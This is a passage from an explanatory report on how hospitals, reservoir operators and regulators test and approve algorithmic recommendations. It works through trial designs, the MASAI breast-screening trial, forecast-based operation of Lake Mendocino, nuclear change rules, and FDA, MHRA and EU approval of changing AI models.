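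| Controlled comparison | Are outcomes better, or not much worse? | Everyone assigned to the new policy | The result meets a target fixed in advance | Harm passes a limit fixed in advance |
| Routine use | Does the benefit last? | Everyone | New sites pass their own checks | Harm rises, or patients, data or software change |

The early stages can detect only large harms. Suppose 40% of patients die under established practice, and a hospital decides to pause the new policy if at least 27 of its first 50 patients die. If the policy makes no difference, the hospital will pause needlessly about 3% of the time. It will pause about 60% of the time if the policy raises the death rate to 55%, but only about 13% of the time if the policy raises it to 45%.

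Rolling back a system also requires that the old way of working still be available. A hospital that has dismissed half its specialists, or whose junior doctors have never worked without the system, cannot revert in a day. Zhao recommends that every study state how the system would be rolled back, what would trigger a new evaluation, and who is responsible for approval.

Not every policy needs every stage. Zhao argues that the evidence required should increase with how immediate and irreversible the action is. A clinic could reasonably test reminder messages on patients with little preparation, because a useless message does little harm. A system that changes drug doses needs far more evidence before it is tested on patients.

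### What a silent trial leaves unknown

Suppose a hospital runs the vasopressin rule silently on 1,000 patients in septic shock. If the proportions match those in the US records, the rule would recommend the drug for about 870 patients, and doctors would give it to about 310. For at least 560 patients, the hospital would learn what the rule recommended but not what would have happened if doctors had followed the recommendation. A longer trial would add more such patients without filling that gap. The trial also wouldn't show how patients would be after two days of treatment guided by the rule, because each hourly recommendation responds to the results of the doctors' treatment.

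The outcomes of a silent trial are therefore ordinary past records, and analysts need counterfactual evaluation to estimate the policy's effect from them. They may be better records, though, because the hospital can store exactly what data the system received and when, and can ask doctors to note why they acted. If doctors record that a patient was frail, for example, frailty is no longer a hidden confounder.

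Predictions are easier to check. If a silent system predicts that 20% of a group will deteriorate, the hospital can count how many do. A silent trial is the best time for this check because nobody has yet acted on the predictions and changed the outcome.

The staff who run a silent trial also need to decide beforehand what to do if the system flags a possible emergency. The trial is no longer silent for that patient if they tell the doctor, but they may be withholding a warning that would have saved a life if they don't. One workable rule is to pass on plain factual errors and oversights, such as a blood result that nobody has opened, but not treatment advice.

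### How overrides dilute an effect

Once staff can see the advice, the organisation is testing a combination of the system and the people who use it. Suppose that acting on the advice cuts the death rate from 40% to 30%, but doctors override it for 60% of patients, for reasons unrelated to their health. The death rate in the group with advice is then

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 36%

so the trial will measure a benefit of 4 percentage points instead of 10. By the formula for comparing two proportions, the trial now needs about 2,300 patients in each group instead of 350. If doctors in the comparison group already take the recommended action for 20% of their patients, the death rate there is 38% and the measured benefit is only 2 points.

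It is safer to analyse all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, and to report separately how often staff followed the advice. Counting only the patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back the confounding that random assignment removed.

If staff override the system as often in routine use as in the trial, the hospital can expect to gain 4 points by installing it. The 10 points measure how good the advice is, and so how much the hospital might gain by persuading staff to follow it. A result near zero may mean that the advice is poor or that hardly anyone took it.

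Overrides also affect later versions of the system. Zhao asks researchers to record whether recommendations alter documentation or future training data. If doctors follow the advice for three years and engineers then retrain the system on data from those years, it will learn partly from its own earlier recommendations, which will look like established practice.

### Randomising patients, hospitals or starting dates

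Randomising individual patients, as the CASPER pilot does, gives the most information per patient, but the same doctors treat both groups. A doctor who sees patients do well after early vasopressin may start giving it early to everyone, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups, as overrides do.

In a *cluster* trial, researchers randomise whole wards or hospitals, so that everyone in one place works the same way. The cost is a larger sample, because patients in the same hospital share doctors, equipment and habits, and each extra patient adds less new information. The required number of patients increases by a factor of

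1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. With 100 patients per hospital and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. A trial that needed 350 patients per group now needs about 1,050, or 11 hospitals in each group. Adding patients at the same hospitals helps less and less, so it is usually better to add hospitals. The Utah and Idaho vasopressin trial reduced the problem by having each hospital use both strategies at different times.

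In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every hospital starts with the old policy and switches to the new one on a randomly chosen date. This suits an organisation that cannot install a system everywhere at once. But the new policy is in use later, on average, than the old one, so its effect can be confused with other changes over time.

Suppose three hospitals adopt a useless policy, one at the start of the second quarter, one at the start of the third and one at the start of the fourth. Over the four quarters, the death rate at all three falls from 40% to 38%, 36% and 34% for unrelated reasons. The average is 38.7% under the old policy and 35.3% under the new one, so the new policy appears to lower the death rate by more than 3 percentage points. Analysts can remove this error by comparing hospitals within the same quarter. Only the middle two quarters allow this, because all three hospitals use the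 old policy in the first quarter and the new one in the last.

A stepped-wedge trial is a poor choice for a policy that might be harmful, because every hospital will have adopted the policy by the end unless someone stops the trial early. The design is better suited to measuring the effect of a change the organisation would make anyway.

For frequent, low-risk decisions, researchers can randomise each decision instead of each person. Zhao recommends these *micro-randomised* trials for systems such as phone apps that prompt people to exercise. The same person receives a prompt on some occasions and not on others, so researchers can measure how prompts affect behaviour soon afterwards but learn little about their effect on health years later.

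### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Some new policies are attractive because they save time or money, and the organisation needs to know only that they do not cause much more harm. *Non-inferiority* is a finding that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The trial succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin.

The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of the old procedure, or a useless replacement could pass. Suppose earlier trials showed that a standard treatment saves 10 lives per 100 patients compared with no treatment, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14. A cautious committee would use the low end, 6, as the benefit. If it wants the new treatment to keep at least half of that benefit, the margin is 3 extra deaths per 100 patients.

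The committee then has to judge what the new procedure offers in return. A procedure that frees half the specialists for other patients might justify a small loss, but one with no other advantage does not. Cost favours a wider margin, because the trial then needs fewer patients. If 40% of patients die under either treatment, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 4,200 patients per group, and a margin of 6 points requires about 1,050. An organisation that picks the wider margin because it can afford only the smaller trial is setting the number of extra deaths it will accept according to its budget.

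Overrides are more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, where they can make a harmful policy look acceptable, than in a search for a benefit, where they make a good policy look useless. Suppose a policy raises the death rate from 40% to 46% when doctors follow it, but they follow it for only a third of patients. The death rate in the policy arm is then 42%. With a margin of 4 points, a large trial would probably declare the policy non-inferior. If doctors then came to trust it and followed it every time, the death rate would be 6 points higher than without the policy.

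Small increases in harm can also add up over repeated replacements. If an organisation makes three successive changes and each raises the rate of harm by 20%, the final rate is 73% higher than at the start. The organisation should therefore compare each new version with the original procedure as well as with the version it replaces.

### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram, but Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify the women whose mammograms need only one reading.

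Testing began with a replay of old images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women in southern Sweden who had later developed *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings. Two radiologists reviewed the same images to see whether any signs of cancer had been visible and whether the system had marked the right place. The replay could identify cancers that the system might have caught, but it couldn't show whether a busy radiologist would have acted on the mark. One of the four researchers worked for ScreenPoint Medical, a company that sells such software.

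In the trial, the software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram. According to Springer Medicine, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could also see the risk score, and marks on suspicious areas in the higher-scoring examinations. MASAI tested the reduced reading and the added help together, so the results do not show what effect either would have alone.

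Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the three planned analyses separately. The first was a safety check on 80,033 women. Most women in the AI group had only one reading, which might have lowered cancer detection, so the researchers required a rate above 3 per 1,000 (Medical Xpress, 2023). The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 with standard reading, and radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

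The safety limit could protect women from a disastrous policy, but it was too lenient to protect them from a moderately bad one. A detection rate of 3.5 per 1,000 would have met the limit, even though radiologists would then have been finding almost a third fewer cancers than under standard reading.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that detection in the second analysis was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. But detection is a surrogate outcome, because screening can detect more cancers by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, while still missing as many dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which include many of the cancers that screening missed.

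This meant the researchers had to wait to count cancers that appeared before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The final results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026).

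| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to stay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. With a margin of 15%, the trial would have failed. A 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group.

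The trial was small for this margin. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If the two methods had been equal, a trial with so few events would have met the margin only about 22% of the time, and raising that to 80% would have taken about 270,000 women per group. The trial met the margin because the AI group had fewer interval cancers. The result is valid, but a sound policy could easily have failed the same test. The results also do not show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

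The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them earlier may still help, and the position paper treats it as a sign of real benefit that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If so, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group at the next round, though the fall will be smaller if some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. MASAI covered only one round, so it could not test this.

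The trial also used one make of mammography machine and one AI system at four Swedish sites (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). MASAI used version 1.7 of the AI system, Transpara, which has since been updated. In Norwegian records, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The share of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%).

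On those figures, the update would roughly halve the share of screen-detected cancers that only one radiologist reads. That looks like an improvement, but radiologists using the new version would work with a different mix of single and double readings from the one in the trial. A clinic that installs it should at least repeat the replay on its own mammograms, then watch its detection and recall rates, which it can measure within months, while it waits for data on interval cancers.

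### Lake Mendocino: storing water on the strength of a forecast

Lake Mendocino is a reservoir in northern California that holds back floods and supplies drinking water. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, ran it for decades by a fixed rule. In winter, operators could store no more than 68,400 acre-feet (about 84 million cubic metres) and had to leave the space above that empty for floods. When a storm filled some of this space, they released the excess as quickly as they could, even if the forecast showed weeks of dry weather. In a drought year, the region would need that water later.

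A committee of federal, state and local agencies and researchers began studying an alternative in 2014. Its program, Ensemble Forecast Operations, takes dozens of possible river flows for the next 15 days and recommends releasing water if too many of them would overfill the lake. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes how the committee tested it.

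For the replay, forecasters reconstructed the forecasts that a modern system would have issued on each day from 1985 to 2017. The committee compared four forecast-based plans with the fixed rule. In its preferred plan, which combined the program with a seasonal storage limit, the lake held 20% more water on 10 May in a typical year. Estimated flood damage averaged $14.9 million a year under this plan and $15.2 million under the fixed rule, a difference the committee did not consider significant.

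A 33-year period has only about an even chance of including a flood that occurs once in 50 years, so the committee also simulated enlarged storms and storms in quick succession. The reconstructed forecasts also tended to predict too little inflow, which is the dangerous kind of error, although they were more reliable for the largest flows.

The committee also ran several plans in parallel on live forecasts. This resembled a silent trial, although some staff could see the results. The usual limit of silent trials hardly applied, because releasing water does not change how much rain falls. A computer could take each day's inflow, subtract the release each plan called for, and work out how full the lake would have been, a kind of calculation that is not possible for a patient in septic shock.

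The committee needed permission to depart from the manual before it could store extra water in the real lake. A 2016 Corps regulation allowed staff to use forecasts for planning, but releases still had to follow observed conditions "to the extent practicable" (quoted in Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*). But the Corps can approve temporary deviations. A minor one is limited to 5% of the reservoir's storage, here 5,825 acre-feet, and a major one requires a risk assessment.

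The committee requested a major deviation in November 2017. Approval took a year, and that winter operators ran the lake under a minor deviation that did not formally use the new tools. From November 2018, they could store up to 11,650 acre-feet above the winter limit, twice what the minor deviation had allowed. The program's output was advisory, and the Corps still made every decision about releasing water from the flood space.

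The first winter was wet, and by its end the lake held no more water than it would have under the fixed rule. In February 2019, forecasts failed to predict that a storm would stall over the river basin, so operators had less warning than they expected, though they managed the releases safely. When the committee considered letting the lake start filling two weeks earlier the next spring, the Corps' local district was reluctant, partly because of that storm. The committee asked for the same storage limit again, and for permission to draw the lake below the usual level before a major storm if the local water agency agreed.

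The second winter was the third driest in 127 years. By the end of it, the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (19%) more than it would have under the fixed rule. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* says the extra water probably kept the reservoir from running dry in October 2021.

Temporary deviations continued until the Corps adopted a revised manual on 22 October 2025, as Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports. The manual keeps the limit of 11,650 acre-feet and leaves its use to the Corps' discretion. The change is more modest than the committee had proposed. According to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice about the draft assessment, the rule relies on a single five-day forecast rather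 than the program's many 15-day forecasts. Sonoma Water, the local agency, still runs the program every day in winter and spring and sends its recommendations to the Corps, so the program remains advisory and staff may override it.

Sonoma Water reports that storage was 20% higher in the first year under the new manual. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a page from CW3E, the research centre that co-led the work, lists the arrangement as permanent as of June 2026. It puts the total gain at Lake Mendocino since 2017 at about 54,500 acre-feet.

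The evidence for the extra water is much stronger than the evidence on floods. Operators could measure the lake and calculate how much water the old rule would have left in it. Sonoma Water reports that seven years of deviations did not increase flooding downstream, but floods are rare. In the committee's model, the lake overflows its emergency spillway about once in 33 years under the fixed rule, which gives an 81% chance of seven years without an overflow. Seven years without one would therefore have been likely even if the new policy had made overflows somewhat more common.

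The case for flood safety rests mainly on the simulations and the storage limit. To release all 11,650 acre-feet in five days, operators would have to let out about 1,200 cubic feet per second more than was flowing in. The Corps tries to keep the river at Hopland, the first town downstream that it protects, below 8,000 cubic feet per second. Operators can therefore return to the old limit before a storm arrives if they get several days' warning, which the February 2019 forecast did not fully provide.

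Jasperse and colleagues state that their conclusions apply only to Lake Mendocino, because every river basin is different. The larger Lake Sonoma, in the same basin, is going through its own trials. Temporary deviations began there in 2023, and Sonoma Water hopes to have a revised manual by 2030.

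## Who approves a departure from practice, and on what evidence

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from trials, simulations and expert review is good enough. The decision depends partly on the standard they apply, because the same evidence can meet one standard and fail another.

### Four standards of acceptance

Under *compliance*, a change is acceptable if it follows a written code. Under *comparative safety*, it must be at least as safe as the organisation's current practice. Under a *fixed risk limit*, the estimated rate of harm must stay below a set number, such as one failure in a billion for a ten-hour flight. An *assurance case* is a written argument that a procedure is safe enough in a particular place. It links each claim to evidence and states the assumptions, so a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

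Suppose a chemical plant has a main cooling pump and a standby pump. Once a month, staff take the standby out of service for eight hours to test it. Maintenance software recommends testing it every three months instead. This would reduce the time the standby is unavailable because of testing, but most engineers would hesitate to test safety equipment less often.

Hidden faults develop in the standby at a rate of 0.25% a month and last until the next test, when staff find and repair them. On average, a fault lasts for half the interval between tests. The chance that the pump is unavailable at any given moment is therefore about

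(0.25% × months between tests) / 2 + 8 / (730 × months between tests)

where 730 is the number of hours in a month. The result is 1.22% with monthly tests and 0.74% with quarterly ones. If the main pump fails once in ten years, and an accident follows whenever the standby is unavailable, the plant can expect an accident about every 820 years now and every 1,350 years under the new policy.

The plant's code requires monthly tests, and its owner accepts no more than one accident in 2,000 years.

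| Standard | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the code allow quarterly tests? | Reject |
| Comparative safety | Are accidents no more frequent than now? | Accept |
| Fixed risk limit | Is there less than one accident in 2,000 years? | Reject |
| Assurance case | Do the figures hold for a pump that stands idle for three months? | Not yet |

A committee that insists on compliance will reject every departure from the code, including good ones. The fixed limit rules out a change that would cut accidents by about 40% and, strictly applied, the procedure the plant already uses. A looser limit would allow changes that make accidents more likely. If the owner accepted one accident in 500 years, the plant could reduce pump testing to once a year, even though this would raise the expected accident rate from one in 820 years to one in 630.

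The comparison with present practice assumes that the fault rate would stay at 0.25%, a figure that comes from a pump staff tested every month. A pump that stands idle for longer may seize or leak. If the fault rate rose above about 0.57% a month, quarterly tests would be more dangerous than monthly ones. The plant's records can't rule this out, because staff have never left the pump untested for that long. A reviewer who finds this assumption in the assurance case could approve tests every two months, which would give most of the benefit according to the program's figures, and consider three months once there is evidence on idle pumps.

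The assurance case does best in this example, but it depends most on the reviewer. A reviewer who did not know that idle pumps can seize might have accepted the argument.

### Who decides inside the organisation

Job titles vary, but the *procedure owner* is the manager responsible for the work, here the head of maintenance. The owner proposes the change and has to make it work. The owner may also gain from it, since quarterly tests need only a third of the labour. A *safety committee* includes people the change would affect, such as the operators who rely on the standby pump. It chooses the standard and sets the limits that would end a trial, preferably before anyone has seen the results. An *independent reviewer*, who had no part in the proposal and does not report to the owner, checks the data and repeats the calculation.

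An independent reviewer should go back to the test logs for the fault rate. A reviewer who takes it from the same maintenance program will reach the same answer, right or wrong, even if they work in a separate part of the organisation.

Hospitals have begun to set up committees to review algorithms. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe one at Duke Health in the United States that reviews decision-support software at set milestones. They note that Duke's framework relies on human judgement and does not specify automated measurements.

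An outside regulator usually has to agree to any change that affects something it has already approved, such as a licence, a product or an operating manual. That is why the Lake Mendocino committee needed the Army Corps' permission to store more water, and why European airlines could not switch to ACAS Xa on their own authority.

### When a reactor operator needs permission

US nuclear regulation draws this line in unusual detail. Under a rule called 10 CFR 50.59, the text of which is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a reactor operator may change a procedure without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change passes two checks. It must not require an amendment to the technical specifications, a part of the licence that sets conditions for running the plant. It must also avoid eight criteria, which come down to these effects:

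- more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis report already covers
- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
- a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- a breach of, or change to, a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
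- a departure from the methods of analysis in the safety report

Suppose the standby pump belonged to a reactor. If the technical specifications require monthly tests, the operator needs the NRC's agreement whatever the calculation shows. Otherwise, the operator has to work through the criteria. The pump would be available more often, but only because staff would take it out of service less often. The chance of a hidden fault would triple, from about 0.13% to 0.38%. An evaluator could well judge this to be more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction and refer the change to the NRC, even though accidents would become rarer.

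The criteria consider only increases in risk, not any benefits that might outweigh them. They seem a reasonable way to decide who should judge a change, since the NRC can still approve it, but they would be a poor way to decide whether the change is good.

The criterion on methods may matter most for machine recommendations. An operator who replaced a method in the safety report with a learned model would need a licence amendment unless the NRC had already approved that model for the purpose. The operator would need the amendment even if the model predicted that the plant would be safer.

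An operator who makes a change without permission must keep a written evaluation of why permission was not needed, and must report such changes at least every two years. Small increases in risk can still add up, because the operator compares each change with a description of the plant that includes the earlier changes. The rule does not define "minimal" numerically, and the earlier test was no more exact. That test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", according to the Federal Register (1999), which announced the present criteria.

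### The UK nuclear regulator and AI

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is still working out how to assess AI. In 2023 it helped fund a project in which researchers wrote example safety cases for AI systems, and in 2024 it published a paper on the subject with the American and Canadian regulators. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR and which is not ONR policy, explains why the work is difficult. Engineers normally analyse hazards by comparing what a system does with a specification of what it should do. Learned systems generally lack such a specification, and their reasoning is hard to inspect.

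Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators and safeguards, before the AI component. An unreliable component may be acceptable if the rest of the system can tolerate its errors. For example, a plant could use the maintenance program if separate software blocked any interval longer than three months and an engineer checked each recommendation. Adelard also notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design and maintenance, where a program's output may be easier to verify than during operation.

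### Medical recommendations in the United States

American hospitals can adopt some treatment software that no regulator has examined. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that excluded software does not have to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device requirements before or after it reaches the market.

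The FDA set out its current interpretation of the law on 6 January 2026 in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria, which CITI Program, a training provider, summarises along these lines:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a professional's decision and does not drive it.
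4. It lets the professional understand the reasons for its recommendations.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion. The software must be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Whether software that runs the vasopressin rule qualifies depends partly on what "basis" means. A doctor can see that a patient's lactate and norepinephrine dose triggered the recommendation and can check both against the chart, but cannot check at the bedside whether such patients live longer with early vasopressin. The software might well qualify if "basis" means the measurements, but probably would not if it means the evidence that the treatment works. The first criterion could also exclude a version that read blood pressure directly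 from a monitor.

The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is for, not how doctors use it. In the eye-tracking study at Imperial College London, doctors paid little more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, so doctors who can review the basis for advice may not do so.

The guidance replaced a 2022 version that, according to Covington, critics said imposed conditions the law did not require. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA issued the new version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the new version as a way to promote AI innovation, although the text does not mention AI. If software falls outside the definition of a device, the hospital's own committee may be the only body that examines it before use.

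### Staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

The UK may start approving medical AI in stages. In September 2025 its medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* contains the commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of those who gave evidence to the commission did not think the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. According to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, two-thirds of industry respondents said the rules restricted innovation.

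MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal for staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and strict limits, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had performed safely. The first users could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. The commission also recommends monitoring throughout a product's working life, stronger enforcement powers, and lighter oversight where evidence shows low risk.

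These proposals have not changed the law. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, there are 44 recommendations, and the government is expected to respond before any substantial reform.

Staged authorisation suits products whose harms appear quickly. If a model causes cancers that take five years to appear, a one-year first stage will not detect any of them. The regulator would have to keep the restrictions in place for five years or rely on a surrogate outcome.

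### The European Union's revised dates

In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation remains the main law for medical software, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components of critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

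Afdideh and colleagues compare the American and European approaches to devices. A common American route is a form of comparative safety, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The European regulation requires the manufacturer to keep showing that the benefits justify the risks for as long as the device is in use, which is closer to an assurance case.

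### When a new version replaces the approved one

Approval usually applies to one version of a model. The MASAI trial of breast screening took almost five years from its first participant to its final results, and the software it tested has since changed. If a company updates a model every six months, it will have released ten new versions by the time the first patients have been followed for five years.

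A system that learns continuously is even harder to approve. Adelard argues that someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases, so it assumes that systems stop learning before deployment.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes platform trials, in which researchers add each new version as a new group and retire the old ones. This saves setting up a new trial each time, but researchers must still wait for the outcome before they can judge each version. Pooling the versions would give an earlier answer only if they were equally good, which the trial is meant to test.

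A *predetermined change control plan* lets a regulator approve a series of updates in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what their effects might be. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Under an approved plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, but some other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The UK commission recommends a similar system. The EU's AI Act provides for changes planned in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the American plan.

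Deciding which changes a plan should cover is hard. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 discussion among regulators, companies and clinicians, and is not MHRA policy. Participants accepted that a plan cannot cover a change in a product's purpose or risk class, and thought it would usually not cover a switch to a new version of an underlying language model. They also worried that many small updates could together make a product effectively new, but could not say at what point.

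Participants also felt that a plan should not include changes whose effects nobody can adequately monitor. Few updates to a policy with a five-year outcome would meet that standard.

### AEGIS

AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues developed in Sweden, turns a change control plan into explicit rules. Each time developers retrain a model, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of cases that no version has trained on. It also measures how much the latest patients differ from earlier ones. It then approves the new version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use.

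Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated AEGIS on 11 successive versions of a model that detects sepsis. The first version detected 72.3% of the sepsis cases in the fixed set. AEGIS would reject any version that detected less than 65%, and would normally send clinicians any version that fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the first. One later version detected 70.2% and went to review. The next detected 69.7%, yet AEGIS approved it while raising an alarm about the version in use. Without the alarm system, the rules would have sent this version to clinicians too. Explicit rules can still interact in ways a committee might not expect.

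The researchers created most of the difficult cases to trigger each kind of decision. They describe the thresholds as illustrative and did not evaluate any of the models for clinical use.

AEGIS was also tested on a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its outlines match those of experts. One approved version scored 0.742, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. AEGIS rejected all five because they scored below the last approved version. If it had tolerated a drop of up to 0.02 from the last approved version, it would have approved each of them in turn, and the score would have fallen by 0.044 in total.

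The check for changes in the patient population needs many patients. When the researchers tested it on real data from a second hospital, it gave a warning for every batch of 500 patients but for only 11% of batches of 200. A hospital that treats 200 such patients a year might not notice the change for two years or more. The check also covers only the patients' measurements, so it cannot directly detect a change in how those measurements relate to the outcome, which might happen if a new treatment came into use.

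### When an update changes the recommended action

These tests compared the models' outputs with known answers, such as whether a patient had sepsis or where experts had outlined a tumour. A treatment recommendation has no such answer, because the records contain only the outcome of what the doctor did. If retraining moved the vasopressin rule's typical starting dose from 0.20 to 0.12, testing it on a fixed set of old cases could show that the advice had changed, but not whether it had improved.

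Measures of overall performance can also hide such a change. Suppose two versions recommend the same treatment for 9,500 of 10,000 patients, and the new version's choice for the other 500 raises their death rate from 40% to 50%. That is 50 extra deaths, but the death rate among all 10,000 rises only from 40% to 40.5%. By the formula for comparing two proportions, a trial in all patients would need about 151,000 in each group to detect this increase. A trial limited to patients for whom the versions disagree would need about 385 in each group, and hospitals could find these 770 by screening about 15,400 patients.

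An organisation should therefore start by finding out where the two versions disagree. Afdideh and colleagues suggest running older, validated versions silently beside the current one, so that sudden disagreement can reveal tampering with the data. This would also identify patients whose recommended treatment changed because of an update.

Neither change control plans nor AEGIS settles how much new evidence a changed recommendation needs. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought a change affecting clinical decisions might be significant even if the model's measured performance stayed the same, but did not agree on a threshold.

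A hospital could adapt the nuclear rule by approving the procedure instead of the software. It would approve starting vasopressin at 0.20, and treat a software version that recommends 0.12 as a proposal to change the procedure. Evidence about the old version would still count for patients whose treatment stayed the same, so the hospital would need new evidence only for the rest. This works if the policy is simple enough to write down. With a policy like the ACAS X table, engineers would first have to run both versions on the same encounters to find what had changed.

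## Why adoption is delayed, and when delay is worth its cost

The Lake Mendocino study began in 2014, and the revised manual came in 2025. During some of that time the committee learned things that could have changed the decision, such as how operators managed when a forecast failed in February 2019, but it probably learned much less in the year it spent waiting for the Army Corps to approve the first major deviation. Delay has several causes, and only some of them benefit the organisation.

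### Waiting for outcomes

Gathering evidence about a slow outcome usually takes longer than the outcome takes to appear. The MASAI trial of breast screening took almost five years, although it needed only two years of follow-up to answer its question. More screening sites could have shortened the 20 months of recruitment, and collecting the results faster might have shortened the 13 months between the end of follow-up and publication.

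### Liability for unusual treatment

In the United States, an injured patient who sues a doctor generally has to show that the doctor fell short of what a competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, warned that this rule could discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI. According to MedTech Dive's summary, the law protects doctors who follow the standard of care, so they have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

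Suppose a new rule lowers deaths from 40 to 30 in every 100 patients. Suppose also that courts never hold doctors liable for a death under standard care, but hold them liable for one in ten deaths under nonstandard care. Doctors who follow the rule rather than established practice then prevent ten deaths per 100 patients but lose three lawsuits instead of none.

Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, predicted that the law would change to let doctors cite their reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care, well before courts held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

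*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge such cases. In March 2020, each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's approved AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose, either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

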